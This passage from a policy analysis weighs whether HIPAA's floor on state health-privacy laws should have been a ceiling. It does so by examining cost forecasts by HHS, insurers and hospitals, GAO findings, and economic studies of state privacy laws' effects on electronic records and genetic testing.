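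Even when a state tries something new, nobody may find out whether it worked. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, rank policy experiments by rigor and by which level of government designs and runs them. A rigorous trial of a privacy law would measure breaches or patients' trust before and after the law took effect and compare the results with those in similar states. Legislatures can pass a privacy law without arranging such a trial. The spread of California's breach notification law shows that states copy one another, but 44 states could also copy a law that achieved nothing. New laws do at least show whether companies can comply with them.

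Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, add scarce resources to the list of obstacles. They argue that networks of outside organisations, rather than states acting alone, do much of the experimenting. This partly answers Rose-Ackerman, because a national advocacy group that pays to develop a new law gains when other states copy it. But such a group may be a poor judge of whether its law works. They want courts to stop trying to protect state autonomy and instead set ground rules for competition between these networks. The networks would still need a legislature with the power to pass their bills, and under a federal ceiling only Congress would have that power.

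### What variation costs, and what learning must be worth

A simple model helps show when differences between state rules are expensive. Let *F* be what a firm pays each year to comply with its first set of rules, and let *g* be the cost of each additional set it must handle separately. If a federal ceiling bars states from exceeding the federal minimum, the firm pays *F*.

Under a floor, the cost depends on whether the state rules nest, as deadlines for handing over records do. If they nest, the firm can follow the strictest rule everywhere and pay *F* + *p*, where *p* is the premium for the strictest rule. If *k* further sets of rules do not nest, it pays *F* + *kg*.

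Schwartz gives an example of two state rules that a company cannot satisfy by following the stricter one. Massachusetts forbids companies to describe the nature of a data breach when they notify residents, while New York requires them to say what kinds of information the breach exposed. Schwartz treats these rules as inconsistent, so a company with customers in both states would need two letters. Even Schwartz would let Congress remove this sort of difference, because it costs money and does little for privacy.

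The number of states matters less than the number of distinct rules. Ten states that copy the same law add only one to *k*. Firms that operate in a single state avoid the problem. Schwartz suggests that this is why the video rental industry did not ask for a ceiling in 1988, when most shops were small businesses with one location.

The figures below are invented. They assume that *F* is $1,000,000, *p* is $150,000, *g* is $100,000 and *k* is 4.

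| Rules the firm faces | Formula | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at the federal minimum | *F* | $1,000,000 |
| Floor, with nested state rules | *F* + *p* | $1,150,000 |
| Floor, with four further sets that do not nest | *F* + 4*g* | $1,400,000 |
| Ceiling at the level of the strictest nested rule | *F* + *p* | $1,150,000 |

If the rules nest, a ceiling saves this firm money only by giving people less protection, because a ceiling as strict as the strictest state's rule would cost the same as the floor. If the rules do not nest, a ceiling can also save the expense of running several procedures at once. A floor can still be expensive when the rules nest. If following the strictest rule everywhere added $600,000, the firm would do better to run separate procedures for $400,000.

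The same figures show roughly how much the country would have to learn from state experiments to justify their cost. Suppose 500 such firms face four further sets of rules that do not nest, and together pay $200 million a year more than they would under a ceiling at the federal minimum. If patients value the extra protection at $80 million a year, the benefits of learning have to cover the other $120 million, or $1.2 billion over ten years. Now suppose one successful state rule, once it spread nationwide, would bring net benefits of $200 million a year for 20 years, or $4 billion without discounting. The experiments would break even if they had a 30% chance of producing such a rule, provided Congress would not have found it anyway.

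With nested rules, the 500 firms pay only $75 million a year extra. Some of that money protects people in states that did not require stricter rules. If people value the protection at half its cost, the benefits of learning have to cover the remaining $37.5 million a year, and a chance of about 9% would be enough.

Policymakers may learn less from nested rules, however. Firms can comply cheaply by following the strictest rule everywhere, but if every firm does so, nobody can compare outcomes with and without that rule. Policymakers would learn whether firms can comply, but not whether the rule does any good.

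The model leaves out two considerations that favour a ceiling. Firms pay to work out which state's rule is strictest, even when rules nest, and there is value in knowing that the rules will not change. The model also leaves out the value of letting states act when a federal rule goes out of date, which favours a floor. Applying the model to HIPAA would require separate figures for *F*, *p* and *g*.

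### Between a floor and a ceiling

Congress can also limit the number of rules without imposing just one. Under the Clean Air Act, California may set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal ones, and other states may adopt California's standards but not write their own. Schwartz suggests this "plus one" approach for privacy if Congress insists on broad preemption. In the invented example, the approach would cost a firm at most $1,100,000 and leave one state free to experiment. Fu and Phillips-Robins say the car industry learned that it could manage two standards but not more. The drawback is that every other state has to choose between the federal rule and California's.

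A ceiling can also be narrow. The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003 sets out when credit bureaus must put fraud alerts on people's files. States cannot change that procedure, but they can still pass other laws against identity theft. Schwartz prefers a narrow ceiling to one that covers the whole subject, because companies get a single procedure and states can respond to new problems.

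Schwartz's other fallback is a ceiling that expires after ten years, so that Congress has to review the results. The history of credit reporting law offers mixed support for this idea. Several federal overrides of state law were due to expire in 2004, and the deadline led the industry to negotiate. The 2003 act gave consumers free credit reports and new protections against identity theft, but it also made the expiring overrides permanent and added new ones.

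## Forecasts of HIPAA's cost and what organisations later reported

Nobody appears to have published separate figures for the cost of obeying the federal rule, meeting stricter state laws and keeping several sets of rules apart. Without them, it is hard to judge whether HIPAA's floor was expensive. HHS, insurers and hospitals each forecast the cost of the Privacy Rule before anyone had to comply, with totals ranging from $3.8 billion to $43 billion. Only the hospitals' forecast included a figure for the state laws that HIPAA left in force, and it was less than a tenth of their total. Once the rule applied, Congress's auditors asked organisations how they were coping but reported no costs.

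### What HHS expected

In November 1999, HHS published a
 draft rule with an estimated cost of $3.8 billion over five years. The estimate left out several expensive provisions because HHS had too little data on them. HHS's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2000), published with the final rule, raised the figure to $17.6 billion over the ten years from 2003 to 2012. HHS attributed much of the increase to covering a longer period and including provisions that the first estimate had omitted.

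HHS counted about 630,000 providers outside hospitals, 6,480 hospitals and 12,200 health plans that would have to comply. It then estimated how many hours each would spend on each requirement and multiplied by a typical wage. For example, it assumed that the privacy official in a doctor's practice would need an extra half hour a week for the first two years, at $34.13 an hour, or about $560 million a year across 630,000 providers. The total depended directly on the assumed hours, which HHS based on talks with providers, its consultants' advice and its own judgement. HHS said that where it was unsure, it had tried to overstate costs.

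Two requirements made up about two-thirds of the ten-year total. HHS estimated that having a privacy official would cost $5.9 billion and that using only the minimum necessary information would cost $5.8 billion. The table of costs gives a first-year total of $3,242 million, but the items add up to $3,542 million, the figure Aronovitz gave the Senate. The ten-year total is correct.

HHS wanted to count only the costs the rule would add to existing practice, but these were hard to isolate because hospitals were already moving from paper to electronic records. HHS gave the example of firewalls. An estimate could include their full cost, because no law had required them before. Alternatively, it could include only the portion that made records safer than they had been on paper, or only what hospitals would not have spent anyway. HHS generally assumed that practices would otherwise have stayed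 the same for ten years, and it acknowledged that any error would probably overstate the rule's cost.

The analysis has no separate line item for state law. HHS noted that Florida alone had more than 60 laws on health information, but wrote that for its estimate "we simply acknowledge the variation in state requirements."

The closest item to a cost of dealing with state law is part of the $598 million that HHS allowed for writing policies. HHS assumed that 216 associations would produce guidance for their members, and that three more organisations in each state would help members fit the federal rule together with state law. For each organisation it budgeted 320 hours of a lawyer's time at $150 an hour and 640 hours of an analyst's time at $50, or $80,000. Its total of $17.3 million is enough for only the 216 associations, so HHS seems to have left out the 150 state organisations. Including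 them would have added $12 million, which is trivial next to $17.6 billion but was the only spending that HHS had tied specifically to state law.

HHS also assumed that every hospital and health plan would use 40 hours of outside legal or consulting help, at a total cost of $112 million. It did not say how much of that time would go on state law. Even if organisations had spent the entire $598 million on state law, that would have been only 3.4% of the forecast. Other lines, such as training, could include some state-law costs too, but the analysis gives no way to separate them.

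HHS had its own reason to want a moderate total, because HIPAA required its standards for health data to reduce administrative costs overall. When it announced the rule, HHS (2000) subtracted the $17.6 billion privacy cost from the $29.9 billion it expected the new electronic claims standards to save, and reported a net saving of about $12.3 billion. A privacy forecast above $29.9 billion would have eliminated that saving.

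### What insurers and hospitals expected

The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, whose member insurers covered about one American in four, hired the Robert E. Nolan Company to make its own estimate. Nolan put the cost at $43 billion or more over five years, Joseph Goedert reported in *Health Data Management* in December 1999 (excerpted in the debate handbook *Privacy Controls Cause a Huge Rise in Medical Costs*). HHS's later figures imply roughly $9.8 billion for the first five years, less than a quarter as much.

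The Nolan study originally estimated the cost of three provisions common to the privacy bills then before Congress, not the cost of HHS's rule. The provisions covered patients' authorisation for the use of their information, their right to inspect and correct records, and the tracking of disclosures. More than half of the total, $23.4 billion, was for changes to systems and other infrastructure. Another $4.4 billion was for the harm Nolan expected to insurers' oversight of patients' care, which is not a compliance cost in the ordinary sense.

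In February 2000 Alissa Fox, a policy director at the association, gave the House Ways and Means Committee a version of the estimate for HHS's draft rule. This version no longer included the $1.9 billion for authorisations, and Fox welcomed HHS's decision not to require new ones for treatment, payment and routine operations. It added about $4 billion for monitoring business partners. The total was still over $40 billion, which Fox called conservative because it left out new legal liability, among other things.

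Fox's first complaint was about preemption. A patient might live in the District of Columbia, work in Virginia and see a doctor in Maryland, and Fox said everyone handling that patient's information would have to work through three sets of local law as well as the federal rule. Fox expected lawyers to reach different conclusions, leading to costly litigation. But none of the five items in the estimate was for state law. Whether Nolan found the cost of state law too hard to estimate or counted some of it under infrastructure, the $43 billion is not evidence of what a patchwork of state laws costs.

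At the same hearing, the American Medical Association also complained about the draft's cost, especially for small practices, and objected that doctors could not ask HHS directly which law to follow. But it wanted stricter state laws to stay in force and thought the draft did too little to protect those laws. An organisation could therefore worry about compliance costs without wanting a federal ceiling. Doctors may have minded differences between states less than insurers did because a typical practice operates in only one state.

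The American Hospital Association hired First Consulting Group to study three provisions that HHS had left out of its draft cost estimate: the minimum necessary requirement, contracts with business partners, and the survival of stricter state laws. The firm's report, *The Impact of the Proposed HIPAA Privacy Rule on the Hospital Industry* (2000), estimated that these would cost hospitals between $4.0 billion and $22.5 billion over five years. The consultants held focus groups and calls with 19 hospital organisations, built a financial model of six of them, and scaled the results up to 6,050 hospitals.

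Almost all of the gap between the low and high totals came from computer systems. Modifying hospitals' existing systems so that staff saw only the information they needed would cost $862 million, while rebuilding or replacing those systems would cost $19.4 billion. The often-cited total of $22.5 billion therefore depends on the whole industry needing major new systems.

State law accounted for $351 million over five years, with $113 million for setup and $59 million a year afterwards. That is about 9% of the low total and 1.6% of the high one, or roughly $58,000 for each of 6,050 hospitals. The money would pay for finding the relevant state laws, comparing them with the federal rule, rewriting procedures, training staff and watching for changes.

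The report names lawyers' time as the most expensive of these tasks on one page, but on the next it attributes more than half of the cost to training and calls lawyers' time the smallest part. This inconsistency matters for the choice between a floor and a ceiling, because if hospitals mainly paid lawyers to compare statutes, an official list of surviving state laws would have saved much of the money without reducing patients' protection. If they mainly paid to train staff in stricter state requirements, part of the $351 million paid for the extra protection itself.

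The $351 million also does not mainly measure differences between states. Most hospital organisations operated in a single state, and even among those with several sites, only 27% operated in more than one. A hospital in Ohio with no patients or suppliers elsewhere would still have to reconcile Ohio law with the federal rule, and that work would cost the same if every other state had identical laws.

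After HHS finished the rule, the consultants interviewed six of the earlier participants by telephone to review their figures for the American Hospital Association's *Report on the Impacts of the HIPAA Final Privacy Rule on Hospitals* (2001). They left the state-law estimate at $351 million because the preemption provision had not changed, but expected a "slight decrease" overall.

That conclusion looks too cautious. HHS had dropped the duty to monitor business partners, and monitoring made up between 37% and 89% of the yearly running costs that the consultants had forecast for that provision. If those shares held across the industry, the change should have removed between a quarter and three-fifths of the provision's five-year cost of $2.4 billion. Several hospitals said they would still review all their contracts and train their partners, but the rule no longer required them to monitor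 anyone.

The interviews also showed that hospitals planned more thorough and expensive programmes when they put a compliance officer or risk manager in charge rather than the chief information officer. Forecast costs for individual hospitals ranged from $411,000 to $4.3 million over five years. Differences in size, number of computer systems and willingness to accept risk explained part of that range.

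The forecasts are hard to compare because they cover different organisations, provisions and periods.

| Forecast | Sponsor | What it covered | Period | Total | Part for state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS, draft rule | HHS | Some provisions, all covered entities | 5 years | $3.8 billion | None |
| Nolan | Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association | Provisions of privacy bills, later of the draft rule, across the health system | 5 years | $43 billion, later "over $40 billion" | None |
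| First Consulting Group | American Hospital Association | Three provisions of the draft rule, hospitals only | 5 years | $4.0–22.5 billion | $351 million |
| HHS, final rule | HHS | Nearly all provisions, all covered entities | 10 years | $17.6 billion | No separate figure |

### How sponsors shaped the figures

A sponsor can influence a forecast by choosing what to count, without anyone falsifying a number. The hospital association, the insurers and HHS each had a decision to influence or defend. The association chose three provisions whose cost HHS had not estimated, so its consultants' total was necessarily additional to HHS's. The insurers counted damage to their programmes for managing patients' care, and HHS counted savings from a different regulation.

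Assumptions about behaviour affected the estimates even more. Nolan estimated that patients' rights to inspect, copy and correct their records would cost almost $4 billion over five years. HHS's draft estimate, as reprinted by First Consulting Group, was $2.4 billion over five years, but its final estimate was under $100 million over ten years. Patients had much the same rights in the final rule as in the draft, so most of the drop in HHS's estimate must come from different assumptions about how many patients would use them and how much extra work each request would create.

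The hospital association had no obvious reason to understate the cost of state law, since it was arguing that HIPAA's provisions, including the survival of state law, were too burdensome. Yet its own consultants attributed far less cost to state law than to computer systems or contracts.

### What organisations reported

Several of the 17 organisations that the General Accounting Office (GAO) interviewed in January 2001 expected the rule to cost more than HHS had forecast. But GAO's Aronovitz told the Senate that neither GAO nor any of the 17 had assessed the cost of the final rule. The insurers' and hospitals' associations were among the 17, and their consultants had by then estimated the cost of only the draft rule.

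HHS expected its August 2002 changes to the rule to save at least $100 million over ten years, according to GAO's *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2002). So none of the forecasts exactly matches the rule that took effect for most organisations in April 2003.

A year later, for *Health Information* (2004), GAO interviewed 23 national organisations, including groups for doctors, hospitals, insurers, researchers and patients. Those representing providers and health plans said that the first year had gone more smoothly than they expected, that early confusion had faded, and that the new procedures had become routine. The American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association had heard relatively few complaints from their members.

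Providers and health plans said they were especially burdened by having to log disclosures, so that patients could ask for a list of them, and having to sign contracts with business associates. Some organisations had negotiated thousands of these contracts, often with lawyers on both sides.

None of the forecasters predicted this very well. HHS expected the privacy official and the minimum necessary requirement to cost the most, and attributed only about 6% of its total to tracking disclosures. The minimum necessary requirement made up $19.8 billion of the hospitals' high estimate of $22.5 billion. By 2004 the hospital association described it as an early worry that had eased once hospitals understood they could share what patients' care required. HHS had also relaxed the requirement for disclosures between providers treating a patient. Nolan did better on tracking, which it estimated at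 about $9 billion, but GAO collected no figures to check that amount against.

The 2004 report is also the best early evidence on state law, though it contains little on the subject. Health plans told GAO that they still had trouble knowing when state law prevailed over the federal rule, which supports what insurers had said in 2001. But organisations did not include conflicts between state privacy laws among their worst problems.

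State law did contribute indirectly to one of the two worst burdens, which was keeping records of disclosures. States require hospitals and insurers to report births, deaths, cancers, injuries and much else, and the federal rule made these organisations record each of those disclosures. Minnesota's health department identified more than 50 state statutes under which organisations may or must release health information to public bodies. Insurers said that some states wanted reports monthly and others quarterly. Organisations said that few or no patients had asked for a list of disclosures.

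A federal ceiling on state privacy law would probably not have reduced this logging, because the laws that require the reports are mostly public health reporting laws, which Congress had exempted from preemption. GAO instead recommended changing the federal rule so that hospitals would no longer have to log each mandatory report to health authorities. Patients would learn from their privacy notice that the law requires some of these reports. HHS had considered an exemption in 2002 but decided to wait for more experience.

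Some states took their own steps to make public health reporting easier. Kentucky, Massachusetts and North Dakota revised their laws or regulations to clarify when providers could report to public health agencies without a patient's authorisation, to bring state law closer to the federal rule, or to make certain reports mandatory. Minnesota published fact sheets for providers that listed which part of the federal rule allowed each type of report.

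Organisations, rather than legislatures, caused much of the remaining variation. Researchers who wanted data from several hospitals needed a review board to waive the requirement for patients' authorisation. Under HHS's guidance, one board's approval was enough, but researchers reported that each hospital often insisted on its own. One health plan was so strict about calls from relatives that it collected 10,000 signed authorisations in a year. Hospitals and insurers could still have made such choices under a single national law.

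The auditors spoke to associations rather than to a random sample of hospitals, and an association may hear mainly from members with problems or report mainly what suits its campaigns. But the groups that had warned most strongly about costs told GAO that things had gone better than they feared, and they gained nothing by admitting it. The report's bigger weakness is that it gives no cost figures. Organisations described the time and money they spent on contracts only as "substantial".

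The burden on patients is missing as well. People filed 5,648 complaints with HHS in the first year. Of the 2,741 that HHS closed, about 35% described conduct that the federal rule did not prohibit, and about 18% named organisations that it did not cover. This suggests that many patients misunderstood their federal rights. Some of the conduct may have broken state law, in which case the patients had complained to the wrong government, as Fox had predicted. GAO's figures do not show how often that happened.

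### Moving records across state lines

If differing state laws cause serious harm, it should be visible when hospitals try to send records to each other. In 2006 HHS began funding the Health Information Security and Privacy Collaboration (HISPC), managed by the research institute RTI International. Teams from 33 states and Puerto Rico examined what hindered the electronic sharing of records. They found that organisations disagreed about when they needed a patient's consent, partly because state laws differed and partly because people misunderstood HIPAA or their own state's law. HISPC catalogued obstacles and possible remedies, so it is good evidence of how differences in state law hinder sharing, but not of how much those obstacles cost.

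Twelve years later, in *Legal Barriers to the Growth of Health Information Exchange* (2018), Michelle Mello, Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues concluded that some legal barriers to exchanging health information remained but that many had shrunk, in some cases simply because people had come to understand what the law required. HIPAA itself did not prevent providers from sharing records electronically for treatment.

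Both sources suggest that uncertainty about the law was itself a problem. A hospital that wrongly believes state law forbids a transfer will still refuse it. Preemption could reduce that uncertainty by leaving fewer laws to read, but so could official guidance. In 2000 the insurers asked HHS for a guide to each state's laws, agreed with that state's government, two years before the rule took effect.

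### Why the cost of state variation is still unknown

HHS estimated the Privacy Rule's cost by comparing the country with the rule to the country without it. Estimating the effect of preemption requires comparing the rule with stricter state laws in force to the rule without them, which HHS's method could not do even with perfect data. HHS excluded what hospitals already spent on complying with state law because it was part of existing practice, but a federal ceiling overriding stricter state laws would have saved some of that money.

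First Consulting came closer to estimating what a ceiling would have saved hospitals, because it tried to cost the extra work created by surviving state laws. Its $351 million could still be too low, since it also leaves out what hospitals already spent on state requirements. It could also be too high, because a hospital under a federal ceiling would still have to compare its state's laws with the new rule at least once to find out which had lapsed and which still applied, such as the duty to report infectious diseases.

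Hospitals are also unlikely to have the largest costs, because most deal mainly with one state, while a national insurer might have to run different procedures in dozens. Nolan's study, which the insurers paid for, did not estimate the cost of running these different procedures, although it could have.

A study that separated the costs would compare spending by organisations operating in one state with spending by similar organisations operating in several. It would also have to distinguish what the law required from what cautious lawyers added. HHS could have asked for such records in 2003, when every covered entity was setting up its procedures. No estimate published since 2020 appears to separate these costs for health privacy, and most organisations have now had two decades to absorb them into ordinary budgets for lawyers, software and training.

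## Statistical studies that compare states with different privacy laws

Hospitals did not record the cost of state privacy law separately, but economists can estimate some of the law's effects by comparing similar hospitals in different states. This is possible because HIPAA left stricter state laws in force. The results suggest that some limits on disclosure slowed hospitals' move to electronic records, while some rules that gave patients control over their information encouraged new technology. The main studies do not measure what it costs an organisation to follow several states' rules at once.

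### How the comparison works

In a hypothetical example, 20% of hospitals in one state and 25% in another keep electronic records. The first state then passes a privacy law, and a few years later the shares are 30% and 40%. Economists would compare the changes in adoption, a method called difference-in-differences. Adoption rose by ten percentage points in the state with the law and by fifteen in the other, so they would put the law's effect at minus five points. Comparing only the final shares would give minus ten, because it would include the five-point gap that existed before the law.

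With many states and years, the same comparison becomes a regression:

*Y*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ + *b*ₜ + *βL*ₛₜ + *cX*ₛₜ + *e*ₛₜ

*Y* is the share of hospitals in state *s* that keep electronic records in year *t*. *L* is 1 if the state has a privacy law that year and 0 if it doesn't, so *β* is the estimated effect of the law. *a* accounts for permanent differences between states, such as wealth, and *b* for changes that affect every state at once, such as cheaper computers. *X* stands for other factors researchers can measure, such as hospital size, and *e* stands for all the factors they can't measure.

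The estimate is right only if adoption would have risen equally fast in both groups of states without the law. Researchers can check whether it rose at the same rate in both groups before the law passed, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it. The assumption would fail, for example, if legislators passed privacy laws because local hospitals were computerising quickly and patients were worried. Adoption would then rise fast in the states with new laws, and the laws would look harmless even if they slowed it down.

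Data on thousands of hospitals don't solve this problem, because if only ten states change their laws, the evidence still comes from ten political decisions.

Economists sometimes try to avoid this problem by using an instrument, something that makes a state more likely to have a law but has no other connection to the outcome. They then use only the differences in law that the instrument predicts. The method works only if the instrument meets both conditions.

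### Privacy laws and electronic records

The best-known study, published in *Management Science* in 2009, is by the economists Amalia Miller of the University of Virginia and Catherine Tucker of MIT. In an earlier draft, *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, Miller and Tucker (2008) asked whether state privacy laws made hospitals more or less likely to adopt electronic records. Patients might accept electronic records more readily if the law protected their privacy, but a law that restricts sharing also makes the records less useful. Part of their value comes from being shared, for instance when an emergency patient can't describe an allergy.

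The draft covers 2,910 hospitals, 41% of which had installed or were installing a basic electronic system by 2005. Miller and Tucker classified states by whether a statute restricted hospitals' disclosure of patient information without the patient's authorisation. About half the states had such a statute in 2002.

In a simple comparison that adjusted for hospital size and similar factors, hospitals in those states were about four percentage points more likely to have electronic records. Miller and Tucker thought this might be misleading, because well-organised and well-funded patients could both win privacy laws and push hospitals to buy new technology. They therefore used two measures of a state's preference for privacy as instruments: the share of people who had signed up to the national Do Not Call list, which blocks telemarketers, and state opposition to Real ID, a federal standard for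 driving licences. With these instruments, privacy laws appeared to reduce adoption of electronic records by 24 percent.

That figure is much less reliable than its fame suggests. The draft's coefficient actually works out to about 24 percentage points, which would mean adoption of roughly 31% with a law and 55% without one. This is a very large effect for statutes with modest penalties. New Hampshire's law, for example, made a hospital liable for $50 per violation per day or for the damage it caused, whichever was greater. However, people in the industry told Miller and Tucker that hospitals feared bad publicity more than the fines.

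The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out no effect at the 95% confidence level. The instruments predict state laws only weakly, scoring 2.98 on a standard test of strength for which economists commonly look for at least 10. Weak instruments can produce estimates that are wrong and look more precise than they are. Because neither instrument changes over time, the estimate compares different states in 2005, not the same states before and after a change in the law.

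As a check, Miller and Tucker repeated the analysis for systems that monitor patients in intensive care. Hospitals rarely share data from these systems, so privacy laws should not affect their adoption. The estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it was negative and about half the size of the estimate for electronic records. The margins of error are so wide that the check can't rule out that something else slowed adoption of both technologies in states with privacy laws.

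Miller and Tucker later used a different instrument, how closely the parties were balanced in each state's legislature. *Frontiers of Health Policy* (Miller and Tucker 2017), a review of their own work, reports similarly large effects with it. This supports the earlier estimates, because party balance has little to do with telemarketing or driving licences.

Miller and Tucker's explanation is better supported than their headline number. In states without hospital privacy laws, one hospital's adoption of electronic records made its neighbours about 7% more likely to adopt them. In states with such laws, they found no such effect when they used instrumental variables. Without instrumental variables, they found the effect in both groups of states, but it was about half as strong in those with privacy laws. In a separate regression that compared the same states over time, privacy laws reduced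 hospitals' response to neighbours' compatible systems by about a third. The results differ in size, but all suggest that a hospital benefits less from having the same technology as its neighbours when disclosure is restricted.

Some reports of the study overstated its findings. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, titled its release *State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%, Warns Management Insights*, but the 24 percent refers to hospitals that installed a system, whether or not they shared anything.

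Computerwoche's *Privacy rules slow adoption of electronic medical records* gives Tucker's explanation of why the laws were expensive. If a state lets only certain staff see certain kinds of information, a hospital may have to pay for filters and access controls before it can use the software. In the same article, Deven McGraw, the director of a health privacy project, objected that the study used old data. That objection is stronger now, because the hospital data end in 2005 and in 2009 Congress set aside $19.2 billion to promote electronic records, which changed hospitals' reasons for buying them. The study may be right about the early 2000s but a poor guide to what the same laws do now.

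### Did slower adoption cost lives?

A delay in buying software matters more if it harms patients. *Can Health Care Information Technology Save Babies?* (Miller and Tucker 2011) links birth and death records from 2,525 counties between 1995 and 2006 to data on the technology in each county's hospitals. Its main regression has the form shown above, but replaces states with counties and the law with the share of births in hospitals with electronic records. When that share rose by ten percentage points, about 16 fewer newborns per 100,000 died in their first 28 days, compared with an average of 521.

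The decline was mainly in deaths from complications that doctors can monitor. Deaths from accidents or birth defects did not fall measurably, nor did deaths among babies whose mothers had received no prenatal care. This makes it less likely that counties with new computers were simply becoming healthier.

The analysis so far does not use privacy laws. Miller and Tucker then used those laws as an instrument for electronic records, assuming that a disclosure law affects newborns only by discouraging hospitals from adopting them. The estimate is too large to take literally. It implies that moving every birth in a county to a hospital with electronic records would prevent 43 deaths per 1,000 births, but only about five newborns per 1,000 were dying.

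Miller and Tucker report that a ten-point rise in electronic records would prevent between 7 and 80 deaths per 100,000 births. Their coefficient and margin of error imply a range of about 68 to 799, so the published range seems to be ten times too small. The top of the corrected range is higher than the total death rate. Miller and Tucker advised caution about the exact figure and treated the result as support for their main estimate, but it adds little support.

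The article calculates its margin of error as if counties in the same state were independent, although they share the same privacy laws. This probably makes the result look more precise than it is. Privacy laws could also affect newborns in ways other than through electronic records. The article cites a survey in which 65% of people worried that patients would hide necessary information from doctors if it went into a computer. If privacy laws make pregnant women more candid, they may improve care directly, and the estimated effect of electronic records would wrongly include that benefit.

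In a second estimate, Miller and Tucker find that privacy laws reduced adoption in a typical county by about five percentage points, when adoption averaged 10% over the whole period. That estimate comes from the version of their regression with the most detail about each law. In the simplest version, the various effects of a disclosure law almost cancel out for an average county. The reduction was clear only in counties with four or more hospitals, as one would expect if the laws reduced adoption by restricting exchange between neighbouring hospitals.

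*Privacy of Digital Health Information* (Miller 2022) describes the 2011 study as replicating the 2009 result over a longer period. The same two economists conducted both studies using much of the same data, so the replication is not independent. In the first study they counted 19 changes in state law after 1996, of which 15 reduced privacy protection and only 4 increased it. In the second they counted 11 states that introduced rules requiring patients' authorisation between 1995 and 2006. The two counts use different definitions, but the contrast shows how much such counts depend on a researcher's reading of the statutes.

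Other economists disagree about whether electronic records save lives. In their 2017 review, Miller and Tucker cite work by Leila Agha, who found little effect on deaths or readmissions among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. They also cite research that found benefits mainly for very sick patients who needed several specialists. Strict privacy laws led to deaths only if they delayed electronic records and the delay harmed patients. The delay is plausible for areas with many hospitals, but the harm is still in dispute.

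### Consent, control and subsidies

A variable that records only whether a state has a privacy law groups very different laws together. Florida let hospital staff use records for treatment without the patient's written consent. New Hampshire required written consent before a hospital released information to anyone not already authorised by law to receive it. In their first study, Miller and Tucker compared stronger laws with weaker ones but found no significant difference.

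*The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) grouped state privacy laws by what the laws required. It studied health information exchanges, which let separate hospitals and doctors share patients' records. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Alessandro Acquisti teaches, the data recorded every half-year from 2004 to 2009 whether each local health care market had an exchange planned or in operation.

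Privacy rules by themselves were generally associated with fewer exchanges. But among states that offered incentives to set up exchanges, only those that also required patients' consent had a net increase in working exchanges. The consent requirement may have reassured patients, or it may have resolved the uncertainty about consent that state teams had reported when HHS asked what hindered sharing. The states that passed both kinds of law may also have been the most determined to make exchanges work, which would explain some of the increase. And a working exchange may not carry many records. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that stricter privacy law always slows technology.

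Miller and Tucker (2018) reached a similar conclusion about genetic tests for cancer risk. Their paper, *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing*, distinguished three kinds of state law. The first requires that patients be told about the privacy risks before a test. The second stops employers or insurers from using the results to discriminate. The third bars anyone who holds the results from passing them on without the patient's consent.

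One study used federal survey data to compare people's use of genetic testing as state laws changed. Only 0.54% of people, or 54 in 10,000, had taken a test, MIT News reported. Laws that gave patients control over their data raised that rate by 83%, to about 99 in 10,000. Laws that mainly told patients about the risks and asked them to accept those risks lowered it by 69%, to about 17 in 10,000. Laws against discrimination had no measurable effect.

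These percentages come from a small number of tests, so a different sample could change them a good deal. But the checks were more convincing than those in the study of electronic records. Miller and Tucker explain in the 2017 review that the laws had no similar effect on HIV tests or flu shots, which the laws did not cover. The effect was larger among people with a family history of cancer, who had more to lose if the results leaked, and absent among people who already had one of the cancers in question. Hospitals were also less likely to offer genetic tests in states that required notice and consent, so some of the fall came from hospitals' costs rather than patients' fears.

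Rules on access to records can also encourage hospitals to adopt technology. In *Expanding Patients' Property Rights In Their Medical Records*, Baker, Bundorf and Kessler (2014) studied state laws that limit what doctors and hospitals may charge patients for a copy of their file. Hospitals in states that adopted these limits became more likely to install electronic records, and patients became more likely to change doctors. Under HIPAA, a state law that gives patients greater rights of access to their records counts as more stringent, so a state can exceed the federal floor in a way that increases the flow of information.

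### Strict rules and varied rules

The regression would need another term, *θk*, to show what a federal ceiling would save. Here *k* is again the number of additional sets of rules a hospital handles separately, and *θ* is the effect of each one. The studies estimate *β*, the effect of what a state's law requires, but not *θ*.

The difference matters for preemption, as it did with Minnesota's strict confidentiality laws. If Miller and Tucker are right, making New Hampshire's consent rule the national standard would end the variation among states but slow the adoption of electronic records in all of them.

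To estimate *θ*, researchers would have to compare hospitals with patients from one state to hospitals with patients from several, all under equally strict laws. The 2008 draft reports that hospitals in chains that spanned several regions were less likely to adopt electronic records, but this is a different comparison because many of those regions were in the same state. Miller and Tucker attributed the result to the chains' old computer systems. They also quote a trade association of clinical laboratories that blamed the "patchwork of state privacy laws" for impeding exchange, but they did not test that claim in their regressions.

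State law was not the only obstacle to sharing. Miller and Tucker also found, in other work summarised in their 2017 review, that hospitals in larger chains shared more data with one another but less with outside hospitals. The pattern was stronger where patients could easily go elsewhere, which suggests that some hospitals withheld records to keep their patients. A single national privacy rule would not remove that motive.

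The studies are still relevant to HIPAA's floor because they estimate the effects of state rules that went beyond federal ones. They give some support to the complaint that strict limits on disclosure delayed a useful technology. But a broad federal ceiling could also have removed the state rules on genetic data and copying fees, and those rules seem to have helped.

None of these results shows whether a privacy law was worth having. A law that slows adoption may still be worthwhile if patients value confidentiality highly enough. *The Law and Economics of Privacy* (Gilman and Wagman 2023), a review of the wider field, found growing evidence on the costs of privacy rules but little on their benefits, which researchers had studied less. Industry databases record software purchases but not a patient's relief that an employer never learned of a diagnosis. The published estimates therefore probably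 make strict laws look worse than they are.

### What a ceiling would have hidden

Economists know less about HIPAA's effects than about those of state privacy laws. The Privacy Rule took effect across the country in April 2003, so the term for that year in a regression like the one above combines its effect with those of everything else that changed nationwide. Miller and Tucker give this as their reason for not using HIPAA's arrival in their 2011 study.

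If HIPAA had been a ceiling, researchers could still have studied the state laws from before 2003. A ceiling would also have let them compare states whose strict laws lapsed with states that had never had any. But they could have learned little from new state privacy laws after that. The study of information exchanges covers 2004 to 2009, and its main finding concerns a combination of subsidies and consent rules that only some states tried.

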